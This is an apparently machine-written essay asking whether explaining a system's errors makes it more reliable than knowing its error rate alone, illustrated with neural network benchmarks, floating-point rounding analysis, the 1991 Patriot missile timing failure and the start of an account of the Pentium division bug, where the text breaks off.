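# Knowing Why a System Errs and Knowing That It Errs: Does Explaining Failures Make a System More Reliable in Use?

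## What an error rate says and what an explanation could add

People depend on many things that sometimes fail, such as measuring instruments, medicines, computer programs and, increasingly, artificial neural networks. A user can know how often one of them fails and can also know why. It is not obvious how knowing why makes it safer to use if the user already knows how often it fails, though it is natural to think that it does. Neural networks have made the question pressing, because they are easy to test and very hard to explain.

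A pocket calculator that keeps eight digits stores one third as 0.33333333, so multiplying by three gives 0.99999999. Anyone who knows that the calculator drops the digits it has no room for can work out beforehand which sums will be wrong and by how much. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, showed AI models from several companies a photograph of coffee mugs and asked how many of those in front had no steam rising from them. The correct answer was four, and more than one model got it wrong. No rule like the calculator's lets a user predict that a model will fail on this photograph but not on the next one.

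Such mistakes are rare. The five best models in that test answered 96 to 98% of its 544 questions correctly on a single try. But the mistakes tend to cluster. The questions come in sets of four close variants, and in one set 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, with 78 failures in 108 attempts. The other three variants together had 11 failures in 324 attempts, although reviewers had checked that all four followed the same logic. Something about that variant makes the models fail, and the error rate doesn't show what it is.

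The *error rate* of a system is the share of cases it gets wrong in a particular population of cases. *Operating conditions* are the inputs and circumstances in which people use the system, which may differ from the test conditions. A *mechanistic explanation* of an error is an account of the parts and steps inside the system that produce it. It implies what would happen if a part or the input changed. The eight digits explain the calculator's error in this sense, because they imply that a machine with twelve digits would be off by less. An *input-output method* is any way of testing, predicting or catching errors that uses only what goes into a system and what comes out. Examples are counting the mistakes on a thousand photographs and asking the same question twice to see if the answers agree.

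### What a neural network is, and why its steps are hard to read

A neural network is a long calculation whose constants, called weights, nobody chose by hand. An image goes in as a list of numbers that record the brightness and colour of each point. The network multiplies these numbers by weights, adds up the products in many different combinations, and applies a simple rule to each sum, such as replacing negative values with zero. The resulting list goes through the same steps with other weights. After many such layers, the last list gives the answer, perhaps a score for each object that the picture might show. A language model is a network of the same general kind that takes in text, and often images, and outputs a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word.

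The weights start random. Engineers run the network on examples with known answers, measure its error, and have a computer nudge every weight in the direction that shrinks that error. They repeat this over a vast number of examples. This process is called training, and no one writes down a rule for recognising a mug at any point in it.

Anyone who has a network's weights can follow every multiplication. But there may be billions of weights, and no designer chose what any of them does, so a person can follow the arithmetic without understanding it. Philosophers use the term *opacity* for this condition, in which the users of a system cannot follow or survey its steps. Researchers in *interpretability* try to overcome it by working out how a network computes its outputs. They have had some success, but their interpretations can easily be wrong.

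Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, give a toy case in which a translation network is trained on sentences where all doctors are male and all males are doctors. One unit in the network becomes active on these sentences and makes the Spanish translation masculine. The training sentences fit both the reading that the unit stands for "doctor" and the reading that it stands for "male", but the two readings lead to different predictions for a female doctor. Lee and colleagues argue that many current readings of network internals have this defect. They add that intervening on a supposed part often disturbs other behaviour too, or works on some inputs but not on similar ones. They compare four families of interpretability methods on whether their claims can be proved wrong, whether they can be reproduced, and whether they predict anything new. No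 family meets all three standards. A user who asks why a network makes errors may therefore receive a plausible guess rather than an explanation.

### The argument that explanation is redundant

Set that difficulty aside and suppose that a correct explanation is available. There is a simple argument that it would still be useless. A firm has tested a system on a large sample of cases, and the cases it will meet in use come from the same population. It has one choice, which is to use the system for everything or not at all. Then

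expected loss per case = error rate × cost of an error.

With an error rate of 5% and a cost of 10 per error, the loss is 0.50 per case. The firm decides whether to use the system by comparing this with what it would lose without it. An explanation of the errors doesn't enter the calculation, because understanding them changes neither their rate nor their cost. If two systems have equal error rates, the firm should be indifferent between them, even if engineers understand one thoroughly and the other not at all.

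The argument seems right given its assumptions, though one of them is easy to miss. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, calls a set of predictions calibrated if the predicted probabilities add up to the number of events that actually occur. A calibrated 5% chance of error for each of a thousand cases therefore means fifty errors. This gives the number of errors without identifying them, and Höltgen points out that this is enough only if the user cares equally about each one. Suppose an error causes a loss of 19 in half of the cases and 1 in the other half, for an average of 10. With the same 5% error rate, the loss per case is 0.95 if all the errors fall in the high-loss half and 0.05 if they all fall in the low-loss half. A tester can fix this by adding up losses instead of counting errors, which requires no explanation of the errors, so the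 argument still holds.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, prove a version that holds even for a user who decides case by case. They measure any piece of information by what an ideal decision-maker could gain from it. Write *a* for an action, *s* for the true state of the world and *u*(*a*, *s*) for how good the result is. Without information about the individual case, the best the ideal agent can do is to pick the one action with the highest average result:

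R₀ = maxₐ E[*u*(*a*, *s*)].

An agent who sees a signal *v* in each case can pick the best action for each value of the signal, and on average achieves

R_V = E_v[ maxₐ E[*u*(*a*, *s*) | *v*] ].

The value of the information is the difference, R_V − R₀. Suppose the signal consists of the input and the system's output. Guo and colleagues show that adding an explanation that a program computes from those two does not raise R_V, because a calculation on data the agent already has cannot add anything about the world that was not in the data.

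This argument depends heavily on the ideal agent, which is assumed to know the full joint distribution of signals and states and so already knows how often the system errs on every kind of input. An actual user knows only one overall error rate, or a few. An explanation might be useful mostly for helping the user learn the pattern of errors that the ideal agent knows from the start. Guo and colleagues make a similar point about people, that anyone who offers an explanation assumes its readers cannot extract everything useful from the raw input by themselves. That assumption is safe when the input is a photograph and a few billion weights.

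### A worked example

The simple form of the argument also assumed an all-or-nothing choice, but users often have options in between, such as checking. Suppose the error rate is still 5% and each error still causes a loss of 10, while checking a case causes a loss of 1 and always catches an error. Every case looks the same to a user who knows only the overall rate. Checking would lose the user 1 and save 0.50 on average, so the user does best to check nothing and accept an average loss of 0.50 per case.

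Now suppose an explanation lets the user separate the cases into two groups, one tenth with an error rate of 41% and nine tenths with an error rate of 1%. The overall rate is still 5%, since 0.1 × 0.41 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.05. But in the first group a check saves 4.10 on average, well above its price.

| What the user checks | Cost of checks | Cost of uncaught errors | Loss per case |
|---|---|---|---|
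| Nothing | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Everything | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| The marked tenth | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| A tenth picked at random | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Exactly the cases that fail | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |

Checking the marked tenth removes 0.31 of the loss, about two thirds of what perfect foresight would remove. The random tenth represents a mistaken explanation that marks cases no riskier than the rest. A user who believes it ends up worse off than one with no explanation.

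The example was chosen to be favourable. A check is worthwhile only where the chance of an error exceeds the cost of the check divided by the cost of the error, which is 10% here. If the explanation had instead divided the cases into one half with an error rate of 9% and another with 1%, it would have been true and informative about the system, but the user would still check nothing because both rates are below 10%. An explanation changes what the user does only if it moves some cases across that threshold.

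An obvious objection is that the table's results depend only on the split, not on how it was found. Perhaps the user could have found it with a spreadsheet. In a test of 1,000 cases there would be 50 errors, 41 of them in one group of 100. A random group of 100 would contain about five errors, and even the worst of a thousand random groups would probably contain only a dozen or so. Anyone who had recorded the property that separates the groups would notice a concentration of 41.

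In *HumanSightBench*, Su, Lin and colleagues (2026) sorted 2,876 visual questions, all of which human testers had solved, by the kind of seeing they require. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 65.6% of the whole set within three tries. It solved 83.4% of the questions about fine distinctions between similar things but only 27.5% of the questions that ask for a count. This breakdown is more useful than the total, and Su and colleagues obtained it by marking answers right or wrong. They say that the failures do not establish a cause.

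The user also doesn't need to guess the right categories in advance. *From Input Perception to Predictive Insight* (2025) describes a way to predict a language model's errors before it answers, using the probabilities it assigns to the words of the question. These probabilities were useful for predicting errors across five sets of test questions. The model outputs them, so the method doesn't require access to the model's internal activity or an explanation of what goes wrong there.

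When results improve after someone explains a system's errors, we still have to ask whether a method that used only inputs and outputs could have achieved the same improvement with similar resources and soon enough to be useful.

### Five uses, and their rivals

Picking out risky cases seems to be one of five possible uses for an explanation, and each use calls for a different comparison with the input-output method.

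The worked example uses an explanation to *predict which cases fail*. Sorting past failures is a strong alternative when there are many of them, but it works less well when there are few or when nobody recorded the property that matters.

An explanation could also help with *carrying a prediction to new conditions*. A count of past failures applies only to the conditions under which they occurred. A correct explanation of what causes the errors should let users predict which changes in conditions will cause more of them. Lee and colleagues stress that a network can reach correct answers by a faulty method, and such a fault would not harm the user until conditions changed. The alternative is to retest the system under the new conditions, but that takes time and needs cases with known answers, and people may be relying on the system in the meantime.

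Most people who ask for the cause of a fault are perhaps thinking of *repairing* it. Lee and colleagues cite a network that assessed knee arthritis from X-rays using intermediate concepts specified by medical experts. It did significantly better once experts could correct it at that intermediate stage. But engineers can also retrain a network on the cases it failed and measure it again, without knowing what was wrong. An explanation can also lead them to fix something harmless. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, gives a toy program that has to report whether *x* is 0 or 1. It computes *z* = *x* + 0.3*xy*, where *y* is an irrelevant quantity that is also 0 or 1, and reports 1 if *z* exceeds 0.5. An inspector would rightly object that *y* doesn't belong in the formula, but the program is never wrong, because *z* is 0 whenever *x* is 0, and 1 or 1.3 whenever *x* is 1.

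*Catching errors as they happen* means flagging a particular answer before anyone acts on it. One simple way is to ask the same question several times and compare the answers. Results from Kelly and colleagues suggest that this would catch only some errors. They also scored models on a much stricter measure, which required a correct answer on four tries at each of four variants, and the five best models averaged 85.8%. Across all the models, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got right on some attempts and wrong on others, which repetition would expose. The other half came from questions that a model failed every time, where repetition may well produce the same wrong answer.

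A model's internal activity can also warn of an error, though it does not necessarily explain it. *LLM Microscope* (2025) reports that a language model's internal activity at the first word or word-piece of its answer predicts with about 75% accuracy whether the answer will be correct. Someone using this signal learns that an answer is suspect, but not why. How useful 75% accuracy is depends on how often the model is right. For the system in the worked example, a rule that always predicted "correct" would be 95% accurate but would detect no errors.

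The remaining use of an explanation is *bounding rare failures*. A thousand tests without a failure cannot distinguish a system that never fails from one that fails once in a hundred thousand cases. If failures are very harmful, that difference may be the only one that matters. Someone who understood the mechanism might be able to show that a certain failure cannot occur, or occurs only on inputs of a certain form. The tester can run more tests, or target the inputs most likely to cause trouble, but how well this works depends on how rare the failure is.

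### One system, many error rates

Another condition of the redundancy argument was that the cases met in use come from the population that somebody tested. This condition is stronger than it looks, because a system's error rate can differ for every population it is measured on. GPT-6 Astra solved 65.6% of the questions in *HumanSightBench* with three tries at each, but got 96.8% right on a single try in the test by Kelly and colleagues. Both tests consist of questions that people find easy, though they are not closely matched, since about two fifths of the questions in the second involve no image. Still, a buyer who had seen only one of the figures would judge the model very differently depending on which one it was. Neither figure is the rate for ordinary photographs, because both tests exclude questions that models answered too easily.

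Philosophers call this the *reference-class problem*. Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, says it arises when we can classify an event in various ways and its probability changes with the classification. The photograph of the mugs can be classed as a visual question, a counting question or a question about steam, and its owner has to choose which class's error rate to go by. The narrowest class seems the most relevant, but narrower classes contain fewer tested cases, and a class that fits this photograph exactly contains nothing else. A very broad class, such as all possible arrangements of coloured dots, does not help either. Most of those arrangements are meaningless static, and a network that had to name an object in each would be wrong nearly every time, which has no bearing on how well it does with mugs. Reliabilists face the same difficulty. They hold that a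 belief is justified if it comes from a process that mostly yields true beliefs, so they have to say which cases "mostly" covers.

Vandenburgh gives the example of a program that detects Covid-19 in X-ray images but cannot tell it from SARS, a related disease. Suppose that it flags every patient with either disease and nobody else. In a hospital where 100 of 1,000 patients have Covid and one has SARS, it makes one mistake, an error rate of 0.1%. In a hospital where 100 of 1,000 have Covid and 100 have SARS, the same program makes 100 mistakes, an error rate of 10%, and half of its Covid diagnoses are false.

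Someone with an explanation showing that the program responds to signs the two diseases share could have predicted the trouble before the first SARS patient arrived. A tester with a few SARS images could have predicted it too, but only if they had thought to try them. Vandenburgh argues that trust in a program requires not only a good error rate but also an answer that could not easily have been wrong. A stopped clock that shows 8:14 fails this standard even at 8:14, because it would be wrong a minute later. To find out whether a program fails it, he suggests using an explanation to search for similar inputs on which the program would err, which can then be checked with an ordinary input-output test.

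Roth and Tolbert (2025) argue in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale* that data can go quite far in settling the choice of class without any theory of the mechanism, provided that there are many cases. Suppose two statisticians each have a formula for the risk of error in every case. Both formulas match the observed error rate in every group that anyone has examined, yet they often give clearly different risks for the same case. The cases in which one formula gives a much higher risk than the other are themselves a group. The two formulas have different averages in that group, so they cannot both match its observed error rate. At least one statistician has to revise, and they can repeat the process until large disagreements are rare.

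None of this settles the risk for a single case, because there may be no further data to help choose between two equally well-supported figures. Roth and Tolbert allow that a theory of the mechanism can give grounds for preferring one class to another, but somebody still has to check the theory against data. A firm that processes thousands of photographs can perhaps do without such a theory because it cares about the total number of errors, but a patient with one X-ray has more reason to ask what the program responds to.

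## Rounding error, and the missile battery it disabled in 1991

Computer arithmetic is one of the best-understood sources of error. Nearly every calculation with fractions on a computer is slightly wrong, and mathematicians have spent some seventy years working out where the errors come from and how they grow. If explaining errors helps anyone who depends on a system, it should help here. It often does, but in 1991 engineers who had found a timing fault in an air-defence system did not manage to protect the soldiers who relied on it.

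### How a computer rounds

Computers store most fractional numbers in *floating-point* form, which is scientific notation with a fixed number of digits. In decimal, for example, 299,792,458 becomes 2.99792458 × 10⁸. Computers use binary digits (bits), and the double-precision format keeps 53 of them, or about 16 decimal digits. When the exact result of an operation needs more digits than that, the computer rounds it to the nearest number it can store.

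Analysts describe this with a one-line rule, the standard model of floating-point arithmetic. Write fl for the computed value and ∘ for any of the four operations +, −, × and ÷. Then

fl(*x* ∘ *y*) = (*x* ∘ *y*)(1 + *d*), with |*d*| ≤ *u*.

So each operation returns a result that differs from the exact one by a small relative error *d*. The largest possible size of *d* is the *unit roundoff*, *u*, which is about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ in double precision, 6 × 10⁻⁸ in single precision (24 bits) and 4.9 × 10⁻⁴ in half precision (11 bits). The model applies to processors that work as designed, which excludes the Pentium chips with the 1994 division bug.

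Rounding error is relative to the size of the result, so an error of one part in 10¹⁶ can be large when the result is large. Fillion (2023), in *The semantics and epistemology of accuracy + the epistemology of computational error*, gives the example of adding 10²⁰, 17, −10, 130 and −10²⁰, which total 137. Depending on the order of the additions, a computer will probably return 0, 17, 120, 147, 137 or −10. In double precision, the numbers a computer can store near 10²⁰ are 16,384 apart, so adding 17 to 10²⁰ leaves it unchanged.

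The standard model lets an analyst work out how bad such a sum can get. Suppose the computer adds *n* numbers *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ one at a time. Each addition multiplies the running total by some factor 1 + *d*, and no number goes through more than *n* − 1 additions. The computed total is therefore

ŝ = *x*₁(1 + *t*₁) + … + *x*ₙ(1 + *t*ₙ),

where each *t* collects the factors that its number has picked up. As *TAO* (2025), a paper on checking the computations of neural networks, shows in its derivation, no *t* can be larger than (*n* − 1)*u* / (1 − (*n* − 1)*u*). This is very nearly (*n* − 1)*u* as long as (*n* − 1)*u* is small. Hence, to a close approximation,

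|ŝ − *s*| ≤ (*n* − 1) *u* (|*x*₁| + … + |*x*ₙ|).

If all the numbers are positive, the sum in brackets equals the total, and adding a million of them gives a relative error of at most about 10⁻¹⁰. For Fillion's five numbers, the bound on the absolute error is about 89,000, while the true total is 137. So an analyst can see before running the program that the answer may have no correct digits.

### Backward error and conditioning

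There are two ways to measure how far off a computed answer is. The obvious one is the *forward error*, the distance from the true answer. The other, the *backward error*, is the smallest change to the input that would make the computed answer exactly right. Higham (2020), in *What Is Backward Error?*, credits the mathematician James Wilkinson with developing and popularising this second measure in the 1950s and 1960s. A problem's *condition number* connects the two. It measures how strongly a small relative change in the input can affect the answer, and the rule of thumb is

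forward error ≲ condition number × backward error.

The worst-looking answer to Fillion's sum, 0, would be exactly right if the first number were smaller by 137, a change of about 1.4 parts in 10¹⁸. Storing a number can change it by more than that. The backward error is therefore tiny, and the large error in the answer comes from the problem itself, whose condition number is about 1.5 × 10¹⁸. If 10²⁰ is a measurement, nobody knows it to within 137, so none of the six totals is better founded than the others.

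Fillion and Corless (2014), in *On the epistemological analysis of modeling and computational error*, propose treating rounding error as one more modelling error. Any scientific model already simplifies the system it describes and contains data of limited accuracy, and a computer that rounds solves a slightly different problem from the one it was given. In later lectures, Fillion concludes that if this difference is smaller than the uncertainty already in the problem, the answer is as accurate as the problem allows. For example, if an engineer knows the load on a bridge to within 1%, and the computed stresses are exactly right for a load that differs from the one entered by one part in a billion, the engineer could just as well have started from that other load.

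This seems right to me for measured quantities, but it is less comforting when the inputs are exact, such as amounts of money. It also shows that we can't say how often a computer is wrong without deciding how large an error counts, since by the strictest standard the error rate of floating-point arithmetic is close to 100%.

### A quadratic equation that goes wrong

The equation *x*² − 10⁸*x* + 1 = 0 has two solutions, very nearly 10⁸ and 10⁻⁸. With *b* = 10⁸, the formula that everyone learns at school gives the smaller one as

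*x* = (*b* − √(*b*² − 4)) / 2.

In double precision this comes out as about 7.45 × 10⁻⁹, 25% too small. Cook (2018), in *The quadratic formula and low-precision arithmetic*, ran the same case with the signs of the roots reversed and traced the error to one step.

The computer calculates *b*² − 4 exactly. The square root is almost exactly 10⁸ − 2 × 10⁻⁸, but the numbers that the computer can store near 10⁸ are 1.49 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so it stores 10⁸ − 1.49 × 10⁻⁸. The relative error is 5 × 10⁻¹⁷, well within the standard model's bound. The computer then subtracts this number from 10⁸ and gets 1.49 × 10⁻⁸, where the correct difference is 2 × 10⁻⁸. The subtraction is exact, but it removes the leading digits that the two numbers share and leaves mostly the part that the earlier rounding changed. The relative error grows by a factor of 10⁸ / (2 × 10⁻⁸) = 5 × 10¹⁵, and 5 × 10¹⁵ times 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ is 0.25,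 the error observed.

Unlike Fillion's sum, this problem is well conditioned. The smaller root is very nearly 1/*b*, so changing *b* by 1% changes the root by about 1%. The formula causes the error. If nothing else changed, the constant term would have to be about 0.745 instead of 1 for 7.45 × 10⁻⁹ to be a true root, and that is too large a change for the equation to count as nearby.

*Instability of the quadratic formula* gives the condition number of every step for a similar equation with roots 10⁶ and 10⁻⁶. No step in computing the larger root magnifies a relative error more than twofold, but one subtraction in computing the smaller root magnifies it by about 5 × 10¹¹. The smaller root should therefore lose about 11 of its 16 digits, and the computed value did have only about five correct digits.

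Once the analyst knows which step is at fault, the repair is a line of algebra. Multiplying the top and bottom of the formula by *b* + √(*b*² − 4) gives

*x* = 2 / (*b* + √(*b*² − 4)),

which has an addition where the subtraction was, and returns 10⁻⁸ to full precision. Cook points out that the new formula is no better overall. If we use it for the larger root, the subtraction comes back in the denominator, and the answer is 134,217,728 instead of 100,000,000. A programmer who had found the new formula by trial and error on small roots, and then used it for everything, would have moved the fault from one root to the other. One who understands the fault will use each formula for the root where it adds.

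An average error rate would not have revealed this. Suppose a tester draws a million quadratic equations with all three coefficients spread evenly between −10 and 10. By a rough calculation, the school formula loses half its digits in about one equation in thirty million, so the tester would probably see no failure. But the formula loses them whenever *b*² is large enough compared with the product of the other two coefficients, and that may be true of every equation a particular engineer needs to solve.

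Still, a user can catch this error without understanding it. Putting 7.45 × 10⁻⁹ back into the equation gives 0.255 on the left-hand side instead of zero. Fillion recommends this kind of check, which needs only the input and the output, and uses the leftover amount, called the residual, to estimate the backward error. Repeating the calculation with twice as many digits would both expose the error and correct it, but the same failure would return once *b* was around 10¹⁷, and extra digits use more energy. Cook cites figures by which fetching one 64-bit number from a computer's main memory takes about 65 times as much energy as multiplying and adding with it. Understanding the error adds a description of all the equations that will fail and a repair that needs no extra computation.

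### Where the theory falls short

The bound for a sum assumes that every rounding error is as large as possible and that all of them push in the same direction. This almost never happens, and for large problems the bound is useless as a forecast. Higham (2022), in *Numerical stability of algorithms at extreme scale and low precisions*, considers the standard method for solving *n* linear equations in *n* unknowns. Even on favourable assumptions, its error bound is informative only if 3*nu* is less than 1. The bound is therefore uninformative for systems of 684 or more equations in half precision, and for 86 or more in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with even fewer digits. Yet machine-learning programs routinely compute longer sums in these formats with apparent success. One supercomputer solved about 16 million equations mostly in half precision, far more than the bound can usefully cover, and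 passed an accuracy test set at the level of double precision.

Higham and Mary (2019), in *A New Approach to Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis*, get a bound much closer to the errors seen in practice by treating rounding errors as independent random quantities that average zero. These errors partly cancel, so the bound grows with the square root of *n*, times a modest factor. For a million numbers, it falls from a million times *u* to several thousand times *u*. Higham and Mary admit that the assumption is not strictly true, since rounding is not random and one error can depend on another. Sometimes it fails badly, as when a computer repeatedly adds 1 to a running total in half precision. The total stops at 2,048, because the format cannot represent 2,049 and the computer rounds back down every time. After 5,000 additions the total is 59% too low, a far larger error than the probabilistic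 bound would allow.

A bound that predicts error poorly can still help explain it. Higham writes that the constants are the least important part of a bound, and that its main purpose is to show when the error could be large. The derivation above, for instance, shows that a long sum can be inaccurate because each term goes through so many additions. This suggests a repair without anyone having to measure an error. A million numbers can be split into a thousand blocks of a thousand, each block added up, and the thousand totals then added together. Each number then goes through at most about 2,000 additions, and the bound shrinks about 500-fold with no extra arithmetic.

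Few people who depend on floating-point arithmetic understand it. Dinda and Hetland (2018), in *Do Developers Understand IEEE Floating Point?*, quizzed practitioners likely to use it. The practitioners did only slightly better than chance on the core concepts, did not realise how little they understood, and were less suspicious of strange results than they should have been. Dinda and Bernat (2021), in *Comparing the Understanding of IEEE Floating Point Between Scientific and Non-scientific Developers*, put the same questions to general software developers, who did better than the mostly scientific group in the first survey. Science and engineering still work, presumably because specialists have built their knowledge into the standard programs that everyone else calls. If so, somebody has to understand the errors, but users don't, as long as the specialists' knowledge reaches them in a usable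 form.

### The Patriot battery at Dhahran

The Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to track an Iraqi Scud missile. The Scud hit an army barracks and killed 28 Americans. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, investigated the failure. Its report, *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), traces it to the way the battery's computer handled time.

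When a Patriot's radar detects a possible missile, the computer uses the object's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where the object will be next. The system then searches only a limited region around that point, called the range gate, and if it finds the object there, it treats it as a missile. The computer's clock counted tenths of a second from when the crew switched the system on. To make a prediction, the computer had to convert this count into a number it could use with the speed, and the conversion lost some precision because the computer worked with only 24 bits. According to GAO, the range gate moved off target in proportion to both the missile's speed and the time since start-up.

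The designers had not expected this to matter. They built the Patriot to defend Europe against Soviet aircraft flying at up to about twice the speed of sound. They expected crews to move it often and run it for only a few hours at a site. In the Gulf, it guarded fixed positions for days at a time against Scuds that flew at about five times the speed of sound.

The first evidence of trouble came from Israel, where commanders had attached data recorders to their Patriots. US commanders had declined to use them because they feared the recorders would shut the system down. On 11 February the Patriot project office in Alabama received Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours of continuous running. Officials there told GAO that the system cannot track a Scud once the shift reaches 50%. If the shift grows in proportion to time, that happens after about 20 hours.

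| Hours of continuous running | Error in time (seconds) | Shift of range gate (metres) | Shift in percent, at 20% per 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 20 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 50 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 | 180 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 250 |

The first three columns come from GAO's report *Patriot Missile Software Problem* (1992). A transcription of the report misprints the eight-hour error as 0.0025 seconds. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours, about five times as long as it could run and still track a Scud.

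Restarting the system would have taken 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero. But Army officials thought the Israeli experience was unusual and assumed that other crews did not run their batteries for eight hours or more. They released corrected software on 16 February, five days after the data arrived. On 21 February they told users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate and that better software was on its way. They did not specify how many hours counted as very long, because they presumed that nobody would run a battery long enough to lose its targets. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

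### Why the usual explanation is incomplete

The best-known account of this failure attributes it to the way the computer stored the number 0.1. The clock counted tenths of a second, so the computer multiplied by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 has infinitely many digits, just as one third does in decimal, so the computer cut it off. With 23 binary digits after the point, the stored value is too small by one part in 2²⁰, or about 0.0001%. Over 100 hours that comes to 0.3433 seconds, exactly the error in GAO's table.

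In *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, a short article in *SIAM News* in July 1992, Skeel pointed out that this account doesn't explain the tracking failure, even though its numbers fit well. To follow a missile, the computer needs the time between two radar pulses, not the time since start-up. If it converts both times with the same slightly wrong 0.1, almost all of the error disappears when it subtracts one from the other. The difference is then wrong by only 0.0001%, which is a millionth of a second for two pulses one second apart. A Scud moves less than two millimetres in that time.

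Skeel found out why the errors had not cancelled. The original software was about twenty years old, and programmers had modified it several times to cope with fast ballistic missiles. One modification added a routine that converted clock time more accurately, but the programmers did not insert it in all of the about half a dozen places where the program needed it. The computer was therefore subtracting a crudely converted time from an accurately converted one, and the whole accumulated error went into the time between pulses. After 100 hours, that error was 0.3433 seconds, during which a Scud travels more than half a kilometre.

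As in the quadratic, subtracting two large, nearly equal numbers removes the part they share, so a small discrepancy between them becomes large compared with the result. After 100 hours the clock is at 360,000 seconds, so for pulses a second apart the subtraction magnifies a relative error of one part in 2²⁰ by a factor of 360,000. The discrepancy arose only because someone had made the conversion of one of the two times more accurate. Using the less accurate conversion for both would have worked almost as well as using the more accurate one for both.

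The usual account is right that the computer truncated 0.1, but it gives the wrong prediction for tracking. It could also lead to a bad repair. An engineer who thought the truncation was the whole problem might well add a more accurate conversion wherever it seemed needed, and an incomplete change of that kind caused the failure. Skeel found the gap in the account by working out what it implied for the missile rather than for the clock.

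### What knowing the cause would have added

The Israeli data were input-output evidence, showing that something went wrong after eight hours but not why. Even assuming the shift started at zero, that one measurement was consistent with a shift that levelled off at 25%, accelerated, or jumped at some point. Knowing that the error was a fixed fraction of the time on the clock gave a reason to draw a straight line through the measurement, and one line of arithmetic then put failure at about 20 hours.

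But the Army might also have found the limit without any theory, by running a battery or a simulator for a day during the two weeks between the Israeli report and the attack. The Patriot project office did run an endurance test after the war. An even cruder rule would have been enough. Since the gate was 20% off after eight hours and restarting corrected it, crews could have restarted every eight hours, which would have taken a battery out of action for about 0.3% of the time.

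The Army used what it knew to repair the software, and GAO's chronology suggests it did so fairly quickly. But it did not use the Israeli data to work out how long a battery could safely run, so it had no limit to give the crews. The message of 21 February could easily have included an instruction to restart every eight hours. That would have made operators safer from this fault even if they knew nothing about binary fractions. Learning only that 0.1 has no exact binary form would not have helped them decide when to restart. We can't be sure that the 28 soldiers would have survived if the tracking had worked, since, as Skeel mentions, there were serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all.

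### Rounding in neural networks

A neural network consists mostly of multiplications and additions, so the theory of rounding applies to it too. Beuzeville, Buttari and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic and probabilistic rounding error analysis of neural networks in floating-point arithmetic*, work through a network layer by layer. Call the simple rule that a layer applies to each of its sums the activation function, and let *n* be the number of terms in a sum. The analysis shows that the rounded result of the layer is exactly what the layer would have produced with slightly different weights, each changed by a relative amount of at most about

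(*n* + ℓ/κ) *u*,

where ℓ measures how inaccurately the computer evaluates the activation function and κ is that function's condition number. Repeating the argument for every layer shows that the computed output of the whole network is the exact output of a network with nearly the same weights. Multiplying the backward error by the condition number of the whole network then gives a bound on the forward error.

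The formula's second term becomes very large when κ is close to zero, for example where an activation function flattens out and hardly responds to its input. Beuzeville and colleagues therefore recommend using extra digits for the activation functions rather than for the weights, and they note that earlier experiments by others seem to support this.

For large networks, worst-case bounds again greatly overstate the error. *LAMP* (2026) notes that these bounds on the total rounding error grow exponentially with the number of layers, and proposes controlling the error at each step instead. Yet language models run in 16-bit formats every day. Rounding can still change the output when a model always picks the next word with the highest score and the top scores are close. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) deals with cases in which the same model produces different text in two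 16-bit formats whose unit roundoffs differ by a factor of eight. According to Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, the effect depends on the input. Sometimes a small disturbance dies out as it passes through the layers, and sometimes rounding errors dominate and drive the outputs apart. This explains why a model may answer the same question differently on two machines, but it gives no reason to think that either answer is correct.

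For the quadratic, the exact answer was the true root, but for a network, "exact" means only what its own weights would produce if the computer never rounded. Beuzeville and colleagues tested their bounds on two small networks that sort pictures of clothing, comparing single-precision outputs with "exact" outputs computed in double precision. The errors stayed within the bounds, and the probabilistic bounds were much closer to the actual errors. Both networks classified about 90% of the test pictures correctly. The analysis applies equally well to the arithmetic behind correct and incorrect classifications, and it does not distinguish between them.

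A neural network can likewise give mostly correct answers when its arithmetic is unreliable. *Algorithms and data structures for automatic precision estimation of neural networks* (Netay, 2025) tracks how many digits remained reliable while a network learned to read handwritten numerals. In two of the eleven batches of 60 images it lists, the measure of error that guides the training had no reliable digits left. The network still classified 56 images correctly in one batch and 51 in the other.

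In Fillion and Corless's terms, the rounding slightly changes the problem the computer solves, while the network's mistakes come from the problem itself, because its trained weights don't give the right label for every picture. Computing with more digits would not correct those mistakes, and it is equally unlikely to make a language model able to multiply. Anyone can check a root of a quadratic by substituting it back and seeing whether the result, called the residual, is zero, but no equation shows whether a picture contains a shirt or a coat, so a person has to look at the picture.

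## The Pentium division bug of 1994

The theory of rounding assumes that a processor carries out each operation as its designers intended. The Pentium, which Intel began selling in 1993, very occasionally got a division wrong by much more than rounding allows. Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College in Virginia, encountered the error in June 1994 while adding up reciprocals of prime numbers. According to MathWorks' *Pentium Division Bug Revisited*, he blamed his own programs, then the compiler and the operating system, then other parts of the computer, and only in late October concluded that the chip was at fault. It had calculated 1/824,633,702,441 correctly to about eight digits instead of the usual sixteen.

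Intel had already found the flaw in its own tests and was quietly correcting it in new chips. When the news got out, Intel gave its customers an error rate. People outside the company worked out the cause, most of it within a few weeks, so we can compare fairly directly how useful it was to know the error rate and how useful it was to know the cause.

### Division by table

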